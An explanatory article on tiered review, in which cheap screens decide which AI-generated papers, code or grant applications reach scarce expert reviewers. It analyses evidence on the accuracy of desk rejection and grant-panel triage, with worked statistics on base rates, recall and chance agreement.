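# Rationing expert review of AI outputs with cheaper first screens

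## Why expert review runs short and what tiered review is

Tiered review is a way to check more work than experts have time to read. A first check, called the screen, is faster and cheaper than expert review, and experts judge only the outputs it selects. The screen can be a person or a machine. Journal editors use tiered review when they reject a paper without sending it to reviewers, and grant panels use it when they drop weaker proposals before meeting.

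Journals and funders screened work before expert review long before AI, but the volume has grown. AI systems now produce papers, proofs, software and reports in minutes, while an expert still needs hours or days to judge one. As a result, a screen that used to spare experts some tedious work now often decides what any expert sees. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which errors the screen makes and whether anyone would notice them.

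### The shortage

Machine-learning conferences publish some of the clearest figures on review capacity. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for the main track of its January 2026 conference, according to AAAI (2026). About 23,000 passed a check for compliance with the submission rules and went to review, nearly twice as many as the year before. The organisers enlarged the programme committee, whose members write the reviews, to more than 28,000 people, almost three times its previous size. The number of reviewers therefore grew faster than the number of papers, which shows that review capacity is not fixed. But most members of a committee that nearly triples in a year are new to it, and the committee's size does not measure their expertise.

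Even with all those recruits, the organisers seem to have fallen short of the three first-round reviewers per paper promised in the rules (AAAI, 2025). Jenkins and Taylor (2026) reported afterwards, in *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference*, that every paper had received at least two human reviews.

Other conferences are in the same position. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. At three reviews a paper, that would be more than four per reviewer. For the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations, Hiemstra (2026) shared a screenshot on social media of a table with 55,972 submissions, more than in all the conference's earlier years combined, though a screenshot is weak evidence for an exact count. It is uncertain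 how much of this growth comes from AI-written papers. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) observes that the surge coincides with rapid advances in language models, but the field was growing anyway.

Journals are also short of reviewers. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, published on 1 December 2026, the computational biologist Turner (2026) described a new kind of rejection and reproduced a letter in which a journal declined to review a paper because "our current reviewing capacity has not been able to keep pace". The journal did not give any fault in the paper as a reason. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for one other journal in the previous six months and was turning down more requests than ever. This is one anecdote, but it comes from someone who is both an author and a reviewer.

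Among working scientists, the backlog starts before anyone writes a paper. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it verifying AI outputs. The survey recruited through online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users. For many of these scientists, the scarce resource is laboratory experiments rather than a reader's attention, but the problem is similar because somebody must choose which ideas to test.

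The most detailed record comes from software. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer had called in June 2025 for doubling output with AI. They counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before they enter the product. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

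| At the company He and colleagues studied | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that drew a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewer checked | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did the rate of follow-up fixes. The company may have been reviewing more than it needed to. It may also be accumulating faults that nobody has found yet because, as He and colleagues warn, counts of reversals and fixes miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The company gave its developers AI tools without spending limits, so its jump in output is probably larger than most firms would see.

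All these cases stem from how much work it takes to check something compared with making it. Tate and Yang describe this imbalance in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, drawing on an industry panel they held. A person with no expertise in a subject can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and the expert who has to approve it then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting. They say the writer used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that those shares have now reversed. Some reviewers cope by letting some problems pass. These are impressions, not measurements, but they fit what happened to written comments at the software company.

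AI safety researchers have long worked on "scalable oversight", the problem of how people can supervise systems whose work is too hard for them to understand. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI work threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. They cite a prediction by Anthropic, the developer of the AI system Claude, that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Tiered review can help when experts lack time, because they can still give a sound verdict on the part of the work that reaches them, but it cannot help when they don't understand the work.

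### How tiered review works

AAAI's procedure is a convenient example because the organisers published the rules. A compliance check first removes papers for problems such as excess length or authors' names left in the text. Each remaining paper goes to three reviewers in Phase 1. If their reviews are negative enough, the organisers reject the paper without letting its authors reply. The rest move to Phase 2, where additional reviewers write their own reviews before they can see the earlier ones.

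Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, matched 22,495 papers in Phase 1 to a pool of 24,854 reviewers, with three ordinary committee members and one senior member on each paper. Three reviews per paper come to 67,485 in total. One more reviewer for every paper would add 22,495 reviews, and the organisers avoid one of these for each paper they reject early.

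Phase 1 uses experts as the screen, and it saves effort only because each paper gets few of them. Many other screens take much less effort, such as an editor's ten-minute look or a score from a language model. A machine's opinion doesn't always serve as a screen, however. In 2025, during reviewing for its 2026 conference, AAAI gave 22,977 papers an AI-written review, but each paper also received at least two human reviews, as Verma reports. The AI review was an extra opinion because it kept no paper from human readers.

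People use screens either to find good work or to catch bad work, and the purpose determines which error is more serious. A journal or funder looking for good work sends the promising outputs to experts and drops the rest. Its more serious error is dropping a good output before any expert sees it, which makes that output *wrongly discarded*. A software or security team guarding against bad work sends the suspicious outputs to experts and lets the rest through. Its more serious error is letting a faulty or harmful output through without expert review, which makes that output *wrongly cleared*.

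The two uses differ in what happens to work that no expert reads. The journal rejected Turner's manuscript unread, while the software company could ship code that no colleague had read. A shortage of reviewers can therefore lead the journal to reject good work and the company to release bad code.

Either error counts as a *miss* when it happens because no expert looked. If an expert reads a brilliant paper and rejects it, the mistake is the expert's, and a better screen would not have prevented it. A screen can also send an expert something that did not need expert review. The expert can correct that error, but doing so takes up their time, which is scarce.

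### A worked example

Suppose AI systems produce 10,000 outputs, of which 2% are faulty. That 2% is the *base rate*, the share of all outputs that have the property being screened for. A screen flags 80% of the faulty outputs and mistakenly flags 5% of the sound ones. Experts review the flagged outputs, and the rest are used without expert review.

| | Sent to experts | Cleared unseen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
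| Faulty | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sound | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The experts read 650 outputs, a *pass rate* of 6.5%. The pass rate is the share of all outputs that the screen sends to the experts, whether as promising or as suspicious. These 650 include 160 of the 200 faulty outputs, so the screen's *recall* is 80%. Recall is the share of the outputs one is looking for that reach the experts. The screen wrongly clears the other 40 faulty outputs.

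Experts who picked 650 outputs at random would find about 13 faulty ones, so the screen makes their time about twelve times as productive. Three quarters of the outputs they review are still sound. The screen flags only one sound output in twenty, but sound outputs outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1.

With the same screen and a different base rate, the picture changes a lot:

| Base rate | Faulty outputs in 10,000 | Sent to experts | Faulty share of what experts read | Faulty outputs cleared unseen |
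|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20 | 515 | 3% | 4 |
| 2% | 200 | 650 | 25% | 40 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,250 | 64% | 200 |

When faults are rare, experts read 32 outputs for each fault they find, and a manager might reasonably question whether the reading is worthwhile. When faults are common, the reading is worthwhile, but experts have nearly twice as much of it to do, and about 2.3% of the cleared outputs are faulty, a higher rate than in the whole unscreened batch in the first example. A buyer who knows a screen's recall but not the base rate of faults can tell very little about how much bad work will get through.

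Capacity matters just as much. Suppose output doubles to 20,000 at the original base rate of 2%, while experts can still read only 650. The screen now flags 1,300 outputs, of which 320 are faulty. If the experts read a random half of the flagged outputs and the rest go into use, they see 160 faulty outputs, the same number as before. The number of faulty outputs that no expert sees rises from 40 to 240, made up of 80 that the screen clears and 160 that it flags but nobody reads. The experts could catch more by reading the most suspicious outputs first, if the screen ranks them well, but even a perfect ranking of the flagged outputs would miss the 80 that the screen cleared. The team could also hold back the unread flagged outputs, accepting a delay instead of the risk of using them.

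Giving experts time to review more outputs helps little unless someone chooses carefully which outputs they read. If the experts in the original example had time for 1,000 outputs, and read the 650 flagged ones plus 350 chosen at random from the cleared ones, they would find one or two more faults on average.

The same arithmetic applies when the goal is to find excellent papers instead of faulty ones. The screen sends the experts 160 of the 200 excellent papers, along with 490 ordinary ones, and wrongly discards the other 40 excellent papers. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on which papers are discarded.

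### The argument and its premises

The case for tiered review is that expert time is scarce and a screen can identify where it will do the most good, so a screen followed by experts does better than experts who read whatever they can get to. The worked example assumed its screen's accuracy and treated the experts' judgement as correct, which makes the argument look more certain than it is. The argument needs at least six premises, and evidence has to test each of them because any could fail in a given setting.

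1. *Experts cannot read everything.* The cases above make this plausible, at least for now. But AAAI recruited its way through part of the problem, and a venue could also limit what each author may submit. The premise has to hold after an organisation has tried such things.

2. *The screen's score tracks what experts would find.* Testing this requires a *reference verdict*, the judgement against which one counts the screen's errors, usually that of experts who read the same outputs. There is a trap in the comparison. A screen and an expert may have *correlated errors*, meaning that they tend to go wrong on the same outputs. Where both are wrong in the same way the test records agreement, and the screen looks better than it is.

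3. *Expert verdicts track real worth or harm.* Experts differ among themselves. The *reliability* of their scores is the share of the variation that reflects the work judged and not the person judging. If reliability is low, a paper's fate depends heavily on who happened to read it, and a screen that predicts the verdicts perfectly is predicting something of doubtful value. Experts can also agree and be wrong. If those in the worked example overlooked a quarter of the faults in front of them, they would stop 120 faulty outputs, not 160.

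4. *The losses do not fall mainly on the most important outputs.* Recall counts every output equally. Suppose that one of the 200 excellent papers is worth as much as the other 199 together. A screen that drops 40 papers including that one still has a recall of 80%, and it has lost about 60% of the value. The worry is a natural one for research, where unusual work may look wrong at first glance, and there is a parallel worry about harmful outputs, since the worst of them may be the hardest to spot.

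5. *Producers do not adapt to the screen.* A cheap check relies on cheap signs of quality, and cheap signs can be easy to fake. Fluent, orderly prose used to cost an author some effort. In Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026), the bioethics editor Anna Wexler says AI puts a sheen on articles whose underlying argument "isn't quite there". Turner puts the cost of producing a serious-looking article at effectively zero. Neither of them describes authors who set out to beat a particular screen. Still, a sign that sorted papers well a few years ago may sort them badly now.

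6. *Misses can be detected.* The direct method is an *audit sample*: someone draws a random sample of the outputs that the screen kept from the experts, and experts review it to count the misses. In the worked example, 350 such reviews would turn up one or two of the 40 wrongly cleared outputs, so a precise count takes far more expert time than the screen's owner may want to spend. Without an audit, a wrongly cleared fault may still come to light when something fails. A wrongly discarded paper may simply disappear, and the people who ran the screen would have no reason to think they had lost anything.

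## How accurate desk rejection is

In a desk rejection, an editor refuses a paper without outside review. Researchers know more about desk rejection than about any other quick screen, because a rejected paper often appears in another journal. They can then compare its citations with those of the papers the first editor sent to reviewers.

Desk rejection is usually fast. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* (Nikolić, 2026) describes a single editor who often decides from the title, the abstract and a brief look at the rest. The editor typically gives no specific reason, and the author cannot appeal. Some journals take more care. In *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, Reiter (2026), an editor-in-chief of *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, explains that a second editor there checks every desk rejection except those for wrong format. In some months the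 journal desk-rejects two thirds of its submissions, for reasons that range from invented citations to weak content. Anyone can verify that a citation is invented, but weak content is a matter of judgement, which is what most research on accuracy examines. Nearly all of that research covers papers submitted before language models could write them.

### Citations at four economics journals

The largest body of evidence comes from economics. Card and DellaVigna (2017), in *What do Editors Maximize?*, obtained records of 29,868 submissions made to four leading journals between 2003 and 2013. The editors desk-rejected about 42% of the papers, from 20% at one journal to 60% at another. In 2015 Card and DellaVigna looked up every paper's citations on Google Scholar, which also covers unpublished papers. (These figures come from the working paper; a revised version appeared in the *Review of Economics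 and Statistics* in 2020.)

Card and DellaVigna compared papers with similar fields, numbers of authors and recent publication records. Papers that editors sent to referees received about 75 log points more citations than those the editors desk-rejected. A log point is a hundredth of a unit on the natural logarithm scale, so the papers sent to referees had about e^0.75, or 2.1, times as many citations. This conversion is approximate because about 30% of the submissions had no citations, and zero has no logarithm. Card and DellaVigna therefore used the function ln(c + √(1 + c²)), where c is the number of citations. It is zero for an uncited paper and behaves almost like a logarithm from two citations upwards.

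Some of this gap could arise because papers in leading journals find more readers. Card and DellaVigna therefore also compared desk-rejected papers with those rejected after going to referees. Neither group appeared in the journal that turned it down, yet the refereed group still received about 60 log points more citations, or 1.8 times as many. This is good evidence that the editors could detect real differences between papers on first reading. The gap may overstate how well they did so, because the refereed authors also got advice. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* (Casnici, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2017) found that, among papers rejected by a social simulation journal, those with more detailed referee reports later received more citations. The reports may have helped improve the papers, or better papers may simply attract longer reports.

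Card and DellaVigna used a simple model to turn the gap into a measure of accuracy. Let ω be the part of a paper's later log citations that its field and its authors' records do not predict. The editor's first impression is s = ω + ε, where ε is error, and the editor sends the paper out for review if its expected quality clears a bar. The larger the error, the smaller the citation gap between papers sent out and papers rejected. A gap of 75 log points implies a correlation of about 0.32 between s and ω. The square of that is about 0.10, so the first impression explains about a tenth of the variation that field and authors' records leave unexplained. Field and records explain about 23% of the total variation, and adding the first impression brings this to a little under a third.

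That sounds poor, but the model may understate how well editors judge papers. It treats citations as the true measure of quality, so any luck in citations counts as the editor's error. An editor could not foresee on a first reading, for example, that a topic would become fashionable three years later. The correlation also measures only what editors add to the outward facts about a paper, even though editors can see those facts too.

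A cruder comparison takes in all the information the editors used. At the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, about 40% of submissions went to at least two referees, and on average those papers ranked at the 65th percentile of all submissions by citations. A perfect screen would have averaged the 80th percentile and a lottery the 50th, so the editors achieved half of the possible improvement over a lottery. At the *Journal of the European Economic Association*, which reviewed about 65% of submissions, the average was the 53rd percentile and a perfect screen would have reached 67.5, so the editors achieved only about a sixth of the possible improvement. Card and DellaVigna divide the actual figure by the perfect one and get an efficiency of 0.81 for the first journal and 0.79 for the second. These scores understate the difference between the journals, because a lottery would score 0.63 at the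 first and 0.74 at the second.

Li, in *Desk rejection of submissions to academic journals*, found an effect in the same direction at one leading journal that desk-rejects 62% of its submissions. Its desk-rejected papers were less likely to be published elsewhere than papers it rejected after review, and they had fewer citations than papers it sent to review. Li also found that the journal's editors favoured abstracts with concrete, descriptive wording, so they were responding partly to the writing.

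In economics, editors also set a higher bar for authors who publish a lot. They send these authors' papers to referees more often than those of less published authors, but less often than the papers' citations would justify. Among papers with the same predicted chance of reaching referees, those by authors with four or more recent publications received about 2.7 times as many citations (100 log points more) as those by authors with none or one. In most of these comparisons, even the prolific authors' desk-rejected papers had more citations than the less published authors' papers that went to referees.

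Card and DellaVigna tested whether famous authors get more citations than their papers deserve, in which case editors were right to discount those citations. They showed economists pairs of published papers, one by a prolific author and one by a less prolific author, and asked what the ratio of their citations ought to be. The preferred ratio was only 2% below the real one, with a standard error of 5%. Card and DellaVigna conclude that the citations were fair and that editors and referees were favoring newcomers. However, the respondents saw the real citation counts before they answered, which may have anchored their answers. If the conclusion is right, some of the papers that look wrongly rejected were rejected because of a policy, and editors would still reject them if they read more carefully.

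### Rejected papers in ecology

In ecology, Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, asked authors who had published in 146 journals where else they had sent each paper before it appeared, and used 10,580 replies. They counted a paper as high-impact if its citations put it in the top tenth for its journal. Editors were only 23% as likely to desk-reject a high-impact paper as an ordinary one. For example, an editor who desk-rejected 40% of ordinary papers would desk-reject about 9% of future high-impact ones.

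This result is much more favourable than the one from economics, though the survey is weaker evidence than journal records. About a quarter of the authors replied, and all of them had eventually published the paper in question. Paine and Fox could compare the replies with true rejection rates at only five journals, where the rates implied by the replies were 58% to 71% of the true rates.

Paine and Fox also found that only 3.8% of rejected papers, including those rejected after review, went on to collect more citations than the median article in the journal that had rejected them. This is the share of rejections that look mistaken, but an author or funder would often rather know the share of good papers that the journal lost, which can be very different. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers and accepts 10. By definition, about five of the accepted papers beat the journal's median. If 3.8%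 of the 90 rejected papers also beat it, that is another three or four, so the journal has turned away about 40% of the papers that would meet this standard. At a journal that accepts 84 of 100 papers, the same 3.8% would mean a loss of between 1% and 2%. Paine and Fox found that prominent journals tended to judge better, so the 40% estimate may be too high for the most selective journals.

They also report that 9.2% of rejected papers became high-impact papers in the journal that finally published them. About a tenth of any journal's papers meet that definition, so the rejected papers did almost as well as the other papers in those journals. Most had moved to a less prominent journal, where the competition was weaker.

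An earlier survey, covering papers from 2006 to 2008 in 923 biology journals, found the opposite. Papers that one journal had rejected received significantly more citations than papers published by the first journal they were sent to, according to ScienceBlog's *Study of research manuscript submissions shows initial rejection may lead to higher impact*. The results from ecology depend on where the paper went next. Rejected papers that moved to a journal of similar standing received 16% fewer citations than papers sent there first, while those that moved to a journal of much lower standing received about 3% more. Differences in where rejected papers went could therefore explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

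Neither survey could include papers whose authors gave up on publishing them. Casnici and colleagues searched for 456 manuscripts that the social simulation journal had rejected and found 183 of them. The other 273 may never have been published, or may have changed too much to recognise. Most were probably weak. But if someone abandoned a good paper because it was rejected, later citation counts would not show the loss.

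### The fourteen most-cited papers

The best-known evidence against desk rejection comes from medicine. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) and *The Lancet*. The three journals accepted 62 of the manuscripts, and at least one journal desk-rejected 772. The editors did reasonably well on average, since the rejected papers they had sent for review later received more citations than the ones they had desk-rejected. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, 12 of them at the desk.

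Accounts of the study give different numbers. Siler and colleagues count 808 papers as eventually published. Bloom (2014), in *Peer review and gatekeeping*, gives 757, which counts only rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Adding the 62 acceptances gives 819, 11 more than Siler and colleagues' count. Physics Today's *journal rejection doesnt imply lack of article importance* gives 722 desk rejections instead of 772, which looks like a typo.

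People often take the result to mean that editors turn away the best work in particular. But these journals desk-rejected so many papers that chance alone would have caught most of the 14. At a rate of 77%, a lottery would be expected to desk-reject between 10 and 11 of them. The probability that it would reject 12 or more is the sum of the binomial terms for 12, 13 and 14, which comes to 33%. The answer depends somewhat on the denominator:

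| Basis for the desk-rejection rate | Rate | Chance of 12 or more out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 772 of 1,008 manuscripts | 77% | 33% |
| 722 of 1,008 manuscripts, as in Physics Today | 72% | 19% |
| The 808 published papers, if editors desk-rejected every unpublished one | 71% | 18% |

The last row is an extreme case, chosen to make the result look as surprising as possible, and even there the result would occur nearly one time in five. The absence of any accepted paper among the 14 is no more surprising. The journals accepted 62 of the 808 published papers (7.7%), so 14 papers drawn at random would include none of the 62 about one time in three. At the rates for all 1,008 manuscripts, both results would occur together about one time in five.

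So the 14 papers show neither a bias against the best work nor any detectable skill in recognising it. The screen's recall for these papers was 2 out of 14, or 14%, while its overall pass rate was about 23%. A lottery with that pass rate would on average have a recall of 23%. If the editors had been good enough to let through half of such papers, they would have desk-rejected 12 or more of the 14 less than 1% of the time. With so few papers, the 95% confidence interval for the desk-rejection rate runs from 57% to 98%, so anything between modest skill and a strong bias remains possible. Other evidence is needed to tell whether screens work against novel research.

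The contrast with ecology is smaller than it looks, because Paine and Fox studied the top tenth of papers in each journal, whereas the 14 are roughly the top 2% of a single pool. An editor may well be able to tell a promising paper from a dull one without being able to predict which promising paper thousands of people will cite.

### What citations leave out

Fiona Godlee, then the BMJ's editor-in-chief, replied that the desk rejections were not necessarily mistakes, because the journal chose papers for their relevance to its readers. It could reject an excellent biotechnology study for having no clinical focus. Bloom, the journal's executive editor, similarly said that the research editors look for likely effects on clinical practice and breadth of interest, and do not select for future citations.

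The objection is fair, because a paper may change how doctors treat a disease without many of them citing it, and the most-cited papers tend to describe widely used methods. Citation habits also differ between fields. Card and DellaVigna found that theory and econometrics papers received the fewest citations in their data, and experimental and international economics papers the most. An editor who prefers a fine theory paper to a routine experimental one would therefore look mistaken by this measure. Citations also measure how much notice a paper gets, whether or not it is correct. Still, they are available for both rejected and accepted papers, unlike most measures of worth.

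The objection is weaker because editors do think about citations. Schroter, Weber and colleagues, several of whom are from the BMJ, write in *Evaluation of Editors’ Abilities to Estimate Citation Potential of Research Manuscripts* that many editors want highly citable papers because these raise a journal's impact factor, its average citations per article. They asked ten BMJ editors to predict whether the citation counts of about 500 manuscripts would be zero, below the journal's average, around it or above it. Individual editors were right for 31% to 54% of the papers. About 57% of the papers were below average, so answering "below average" every time would have done about as well as the best editor. The editors' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, ranged from 0.02 to 0.27.

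The task was harder than desk rejection because editors had already rejected the weakest papers, and those sent to reviewers were more alike. The poor predictions fit the medical result, in which editors sorted papers usefully on average but failed to pick out the most-cited ones.

### Whether another editor would agree

One can also test desk rejection without citations, by giving the same papers to several editors and counting how often they agree.

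The journal *Biological Conservation* ran such an exercise in 2018, which Primack, Descoteaux and colleagues (2019) describe in *Are scientific editors reliable gatekeepers of the publication process?* Ten of its editors each judged the same 40 manuscripts from the previous year. The journal had desk-rejected 20 and sent 20 for review, and the editors did not know which. Seven or more editors agreed on 29 manuscripts, or 73%. If they had each flipped a coin, seven or more would have agreed about 34% of the time, so the editors shared some standard. But the threshold is lenient, since it counts a manuscript as agreed even when three of the ten editors dissent.

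On average, 70% of the editors would have rejected a paper that the journal had desk-rejected, and 67% would have sent out a paper that it had reviewed. A paper that went to review in 2017 would thus have had about a one-in-three chance of desk rejection by another editor. Because the journal had desk-rejected half the papers and reviewed the other half, chance agreement is about 50%, and kappa is roughly 0.37. Agreement was probably lower because the editor-in-chief had already removed the papers that were out of scope or plainly poor, and because some editors were judging topics outside their own field.

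A newer test included the easy cases and still found less agreement. Künzli, von dem Knesebeck and colleagues (2026), in *Desk Rejection Decisions*, had the three co-editors-in-chief of the *International Journal of Public Health* separately judge 30 consecutive submissions from November 2024. One editor would have desk-rejected 47% of the papers, another 60% and the third 80%. All three agreed on 13 papers (43%). Random decisions at the same rejection rates would have produced agreement on about eight (27%). Of the 16 papers that the most lenient editor would have sent for review, both of the others would have sent only three. The sample is too small for the exact figures to mean much, but the editors differed widely in strictness. They disagreed mostly over criteria such as novelty and originality.

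After the editors had considered second opinions, full agreement rose to 67%. A rise was partly to be expected, because two of the three had by then read their colleagues' verdicts and reasons, and people who do so tend to converge whether or not the verdicts are right. Künzli and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally test whether the decisions improved. The journal now routinely gets a second opinion, but only on papers that the first editor wants to send to reviewers. That may spare reviewers some weak papers, but it cannot save a good paper that the first editor has refused. The second editor at Reiter's journal checks the refusals, and so could catch a paper that was wrongly rejected.

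## How accurate grant-panel triage is

Many grant funders drop the weaker applications before their expert panels meet, a practice they call triage. It takes more expert time than an editor's desk rejection because two or three experts usually read and score every application first. These assigned reviewers act as the screen, and the funder mainly saves the time the whole panel would have spent discussing the dropped applications. Triage wrongly discards an application if the panel would have backed it after discussion.

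### How two funders drop applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds biomedical research and has triaged applications at its regular panels since 1995. NIH's *Streamlined Review Procedures Used In CSR* gives the steps as they stood in 2004:

1. Each assigned reviewer names the applications that they would place outside the better half.
2. A few days before the meeting, every panel member gets a list of the applications that at least two assigned reviewers want to drop.
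3. Someone reads the list aloud at the start of the meeting. If any one member objects, the panel discusses that application in full.
4. The panel neither discusses nor scores the others, though the applicants still receive the reviewers' written critiques.

*Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* (Haggerty and Fenton, 2018) reports that panels typically dropped about half of all research applications and that most of the rest still won no grant.

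NIH panels now discuss fewer applications. A US government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 forced NIH to cancel more than 370 review meetings. Bruce Reed, the acting director of its review centre, then announced a tighter rule to clear the backlog. *Emergency Modifications to NIH Peer Review* (Reed, 2025) explains that each panel votes to sort its applications into thirds and discusses only the top third. NIH can still fund the middle third without discussion, but not the bottom third. The rule was meant to be temporary, but *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (NIH, 2026) extends it to the January 2027 funding round, for which NIH already had more than 35,000 applications under review.

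Under this rule, panels discuss fewer applications, but two thirds stay eligible for funding instead of about half. Applications in the middle third depend on NIH's programme staff, who may recommend them for funding after considering programme priorities, portfolio balance and available funds (NIH, *My Application Was Scored as “Competitive But Not Discussed” During Review*, 2026). A good application on a low-priority subject could therefore go unfunded. In the 2025 announcement, Reed assured applicants that their likelihood of funding was unaffected. Four months later, Reed's *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review* (2026) still listed an evaluation of the emergency changes as a future task.

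The Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), Canada's public funder of health research, also has three reviewers score each application. Under CIHR's *Project Grant Program* rules, a committee drops an application if its average score is in the committee's bottom 60%, at least one reviewer calls it non-competitive, and no committee member objects. These rules set no fixed cutoff score, but an older version did. In 2006, committees could skip an application only if its average was below 3.50, neither reviewer had placed it in the top half, and every member agreed.

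Both funders thus let a single panel member rescue an application, but this helps only if someone other than the assigned reviewers has read it closely enough to object.

### How often a strong application fails

The main evidence in favour of triage comes from a mathematical model in *A Statistical-Model Validating Triage for the Peer-Review Process* (Vener, 1993). It covers committees of 12 to 20 members, five to eight of whom vote on whether an application is competitive. In the version Vener tested, five members of a committee of 20 vote without knowing who else has the same application, and dropping it takes four votes against.

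Suppose that K of the 20 members would vote against a given application. If the five readers are a random draw from the committee, the chance that they drop it is

[C(K, 4) × (20 − K) + C(K, 5)] / C(20, 5)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Vener found that a highly competitive application would fail at most 1.4% of the time. The formula gives that figure when K is 6, because 216 of the 15,504 possible groups of five readers contain at least four opponents. The 1.4% therefore appears to describe applications that at least 14 of the 20 members would support.

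The result depends heavily on the voting rule. NIH's rule needs only two votes against, usually from three assigned reviewers. A small Australian funder asked for unanimity instead. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes how two of its committee members read each 1,200-word proposal, and a favourable vote from either one was enough to bring it to the committee. The same kind of calculation gives the chance of dropping an application under each rule, again for a committee of 20:

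| Members of 20 who would vote against | Four of five must vote against (Vener) | Two of three (NIH, before any objection) | Both of two (Australian scheme) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | 9% | 3% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 20% | 8% |
| 10 | 15% | 50% | 24% |
| 12 | 31% | 66% | 35% |
| 16 | 75% | 91% | 63% |

An application that 14 of the 20 members would support has a one-in-five chance of ending up on NIH's list, and it then needs another member to speak up for it. The Australian rule uses one fewer reader and protects such an application better, but it also sends more weak applications to the committee.

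Vener tested the model on 73 applications to the National Cancer Institute, a part of NIH, in 1993. The readers dropped 19 of them, and the committee reviewed the other 54 as usual. On NIH's scale, where lower scores are better, an application needed a score below 190 to win funding. Four of those 54 had received three votes against, one short of the number needed to drop them, and none came close to funding. Another 13 had received two votes against, and none of them scored below 190.

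This is reassuring, because the 19 dropped applications had even more votes against them. But nobody reviewed those 19 in full, so the test could not have detected a wrongly discarded one. Also, with no winners among only 17 applications, the true success rate could still be as high as about 16%, at 95% confidence.

### Applications near the line

A simulation of triage at CIHR gives much higher odds of error. *Streamlining Grant Applications* assumes that the funder automatically drops any application whose three reviewers give it an average below 4.0, on a scale that runs to 4.9. Applications with a true score of 4.1 to 4.3 then have a 20–40% chance of being dropped. The simulation also gives a 44% probability, with an interval from 7% to 93%, that 15 new reviewers would rate the dropped applications above 4.0 on average. An interval that wide means that three scores provide very little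 information about a borderline application.

A simple calculation reproduces the 20–40% figure and shows how it fits with Vener's 1.4%. Suppose each reviewer's score varies around the true score with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The average of three scores then has a standard deviation of 0.7/√3, or about 0.4 points.

| True score | Chance that the average falls below 4.0 |
|---|---|
| 4.1 | 40% |
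| 4.3 | 23% |
| 4.5 | 11% |
| 4.7 | 4% |
| 4.9 | 1% |

The normal distribution is only a rough fit, since no reviewer can give more than 4.9. Errors are concentrated near the cutoff. Vener's figure is for applications with broad support, which score well above the cutoff, while the simulation's figure is for those just over it. A funder can therefore drop very few outstanding applications and still decide the borderline ones almost at random.

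The simulation also counts any application with a true score above 4.0 as fundable, so it uses the same cutoff for triage and funding. If there is only enough money to fund applications above 4.5, an applicant whose 4.1 application is dropped at triage loses only the committee's comments. CIHR's present rule is more lenient than the simulated one, because it keeps the top 40% of applications by average score and lets any committee member object to dropping an application.

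### Reviewing without a discussion

*Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* (Bieri, Roser and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the panel meeting was needed, using 134 applications from early-career researchers to the Swiss National Science Foundation. Two panel members scored each application. The foundation funded the 37 highest-ranked applications without discussion, rejected another 30 without discussion and sent the remaining 67 to a panel meeting. Bieri and colleagues then simulated a cheaper procedure that funded the same number of applications on scores alone, either from those two members or with a third reviewer added.

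| Official route | Applications | Agreement with two reviewers' scores | Agreement with three reviewers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded outright | 37 | 100% | 97% |
| Discussed | 67 | 73% | 64% |
| Rejected outright | 30 | 100% | 97% |

The perfect agreement in the two-reviewer column means little, because both procedures used the same two people's scores, and those scores had already decided which applications skipped the meeting. The third reviewer added a new opinion, which changed the outcome for one of the 37 applications and one of the 30. But the simulation averaged the third score with the two original ones, so a new opinion could rarely change the result. The panel never discussed the 30 rejected applications, so nobody knows whether it would have accepted any.

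The discussed applications give better information, although here too the procedures being compared share reviewers. The panel funded 35 of these 67 applications, so two unrelated procedures would agree about half the time by chance. Corrected for chance, 73% agreement is a kappa of about 0.46 and 64% is about 0.28. Discussion changed many outcomes, but the study can't show whether it improved them.

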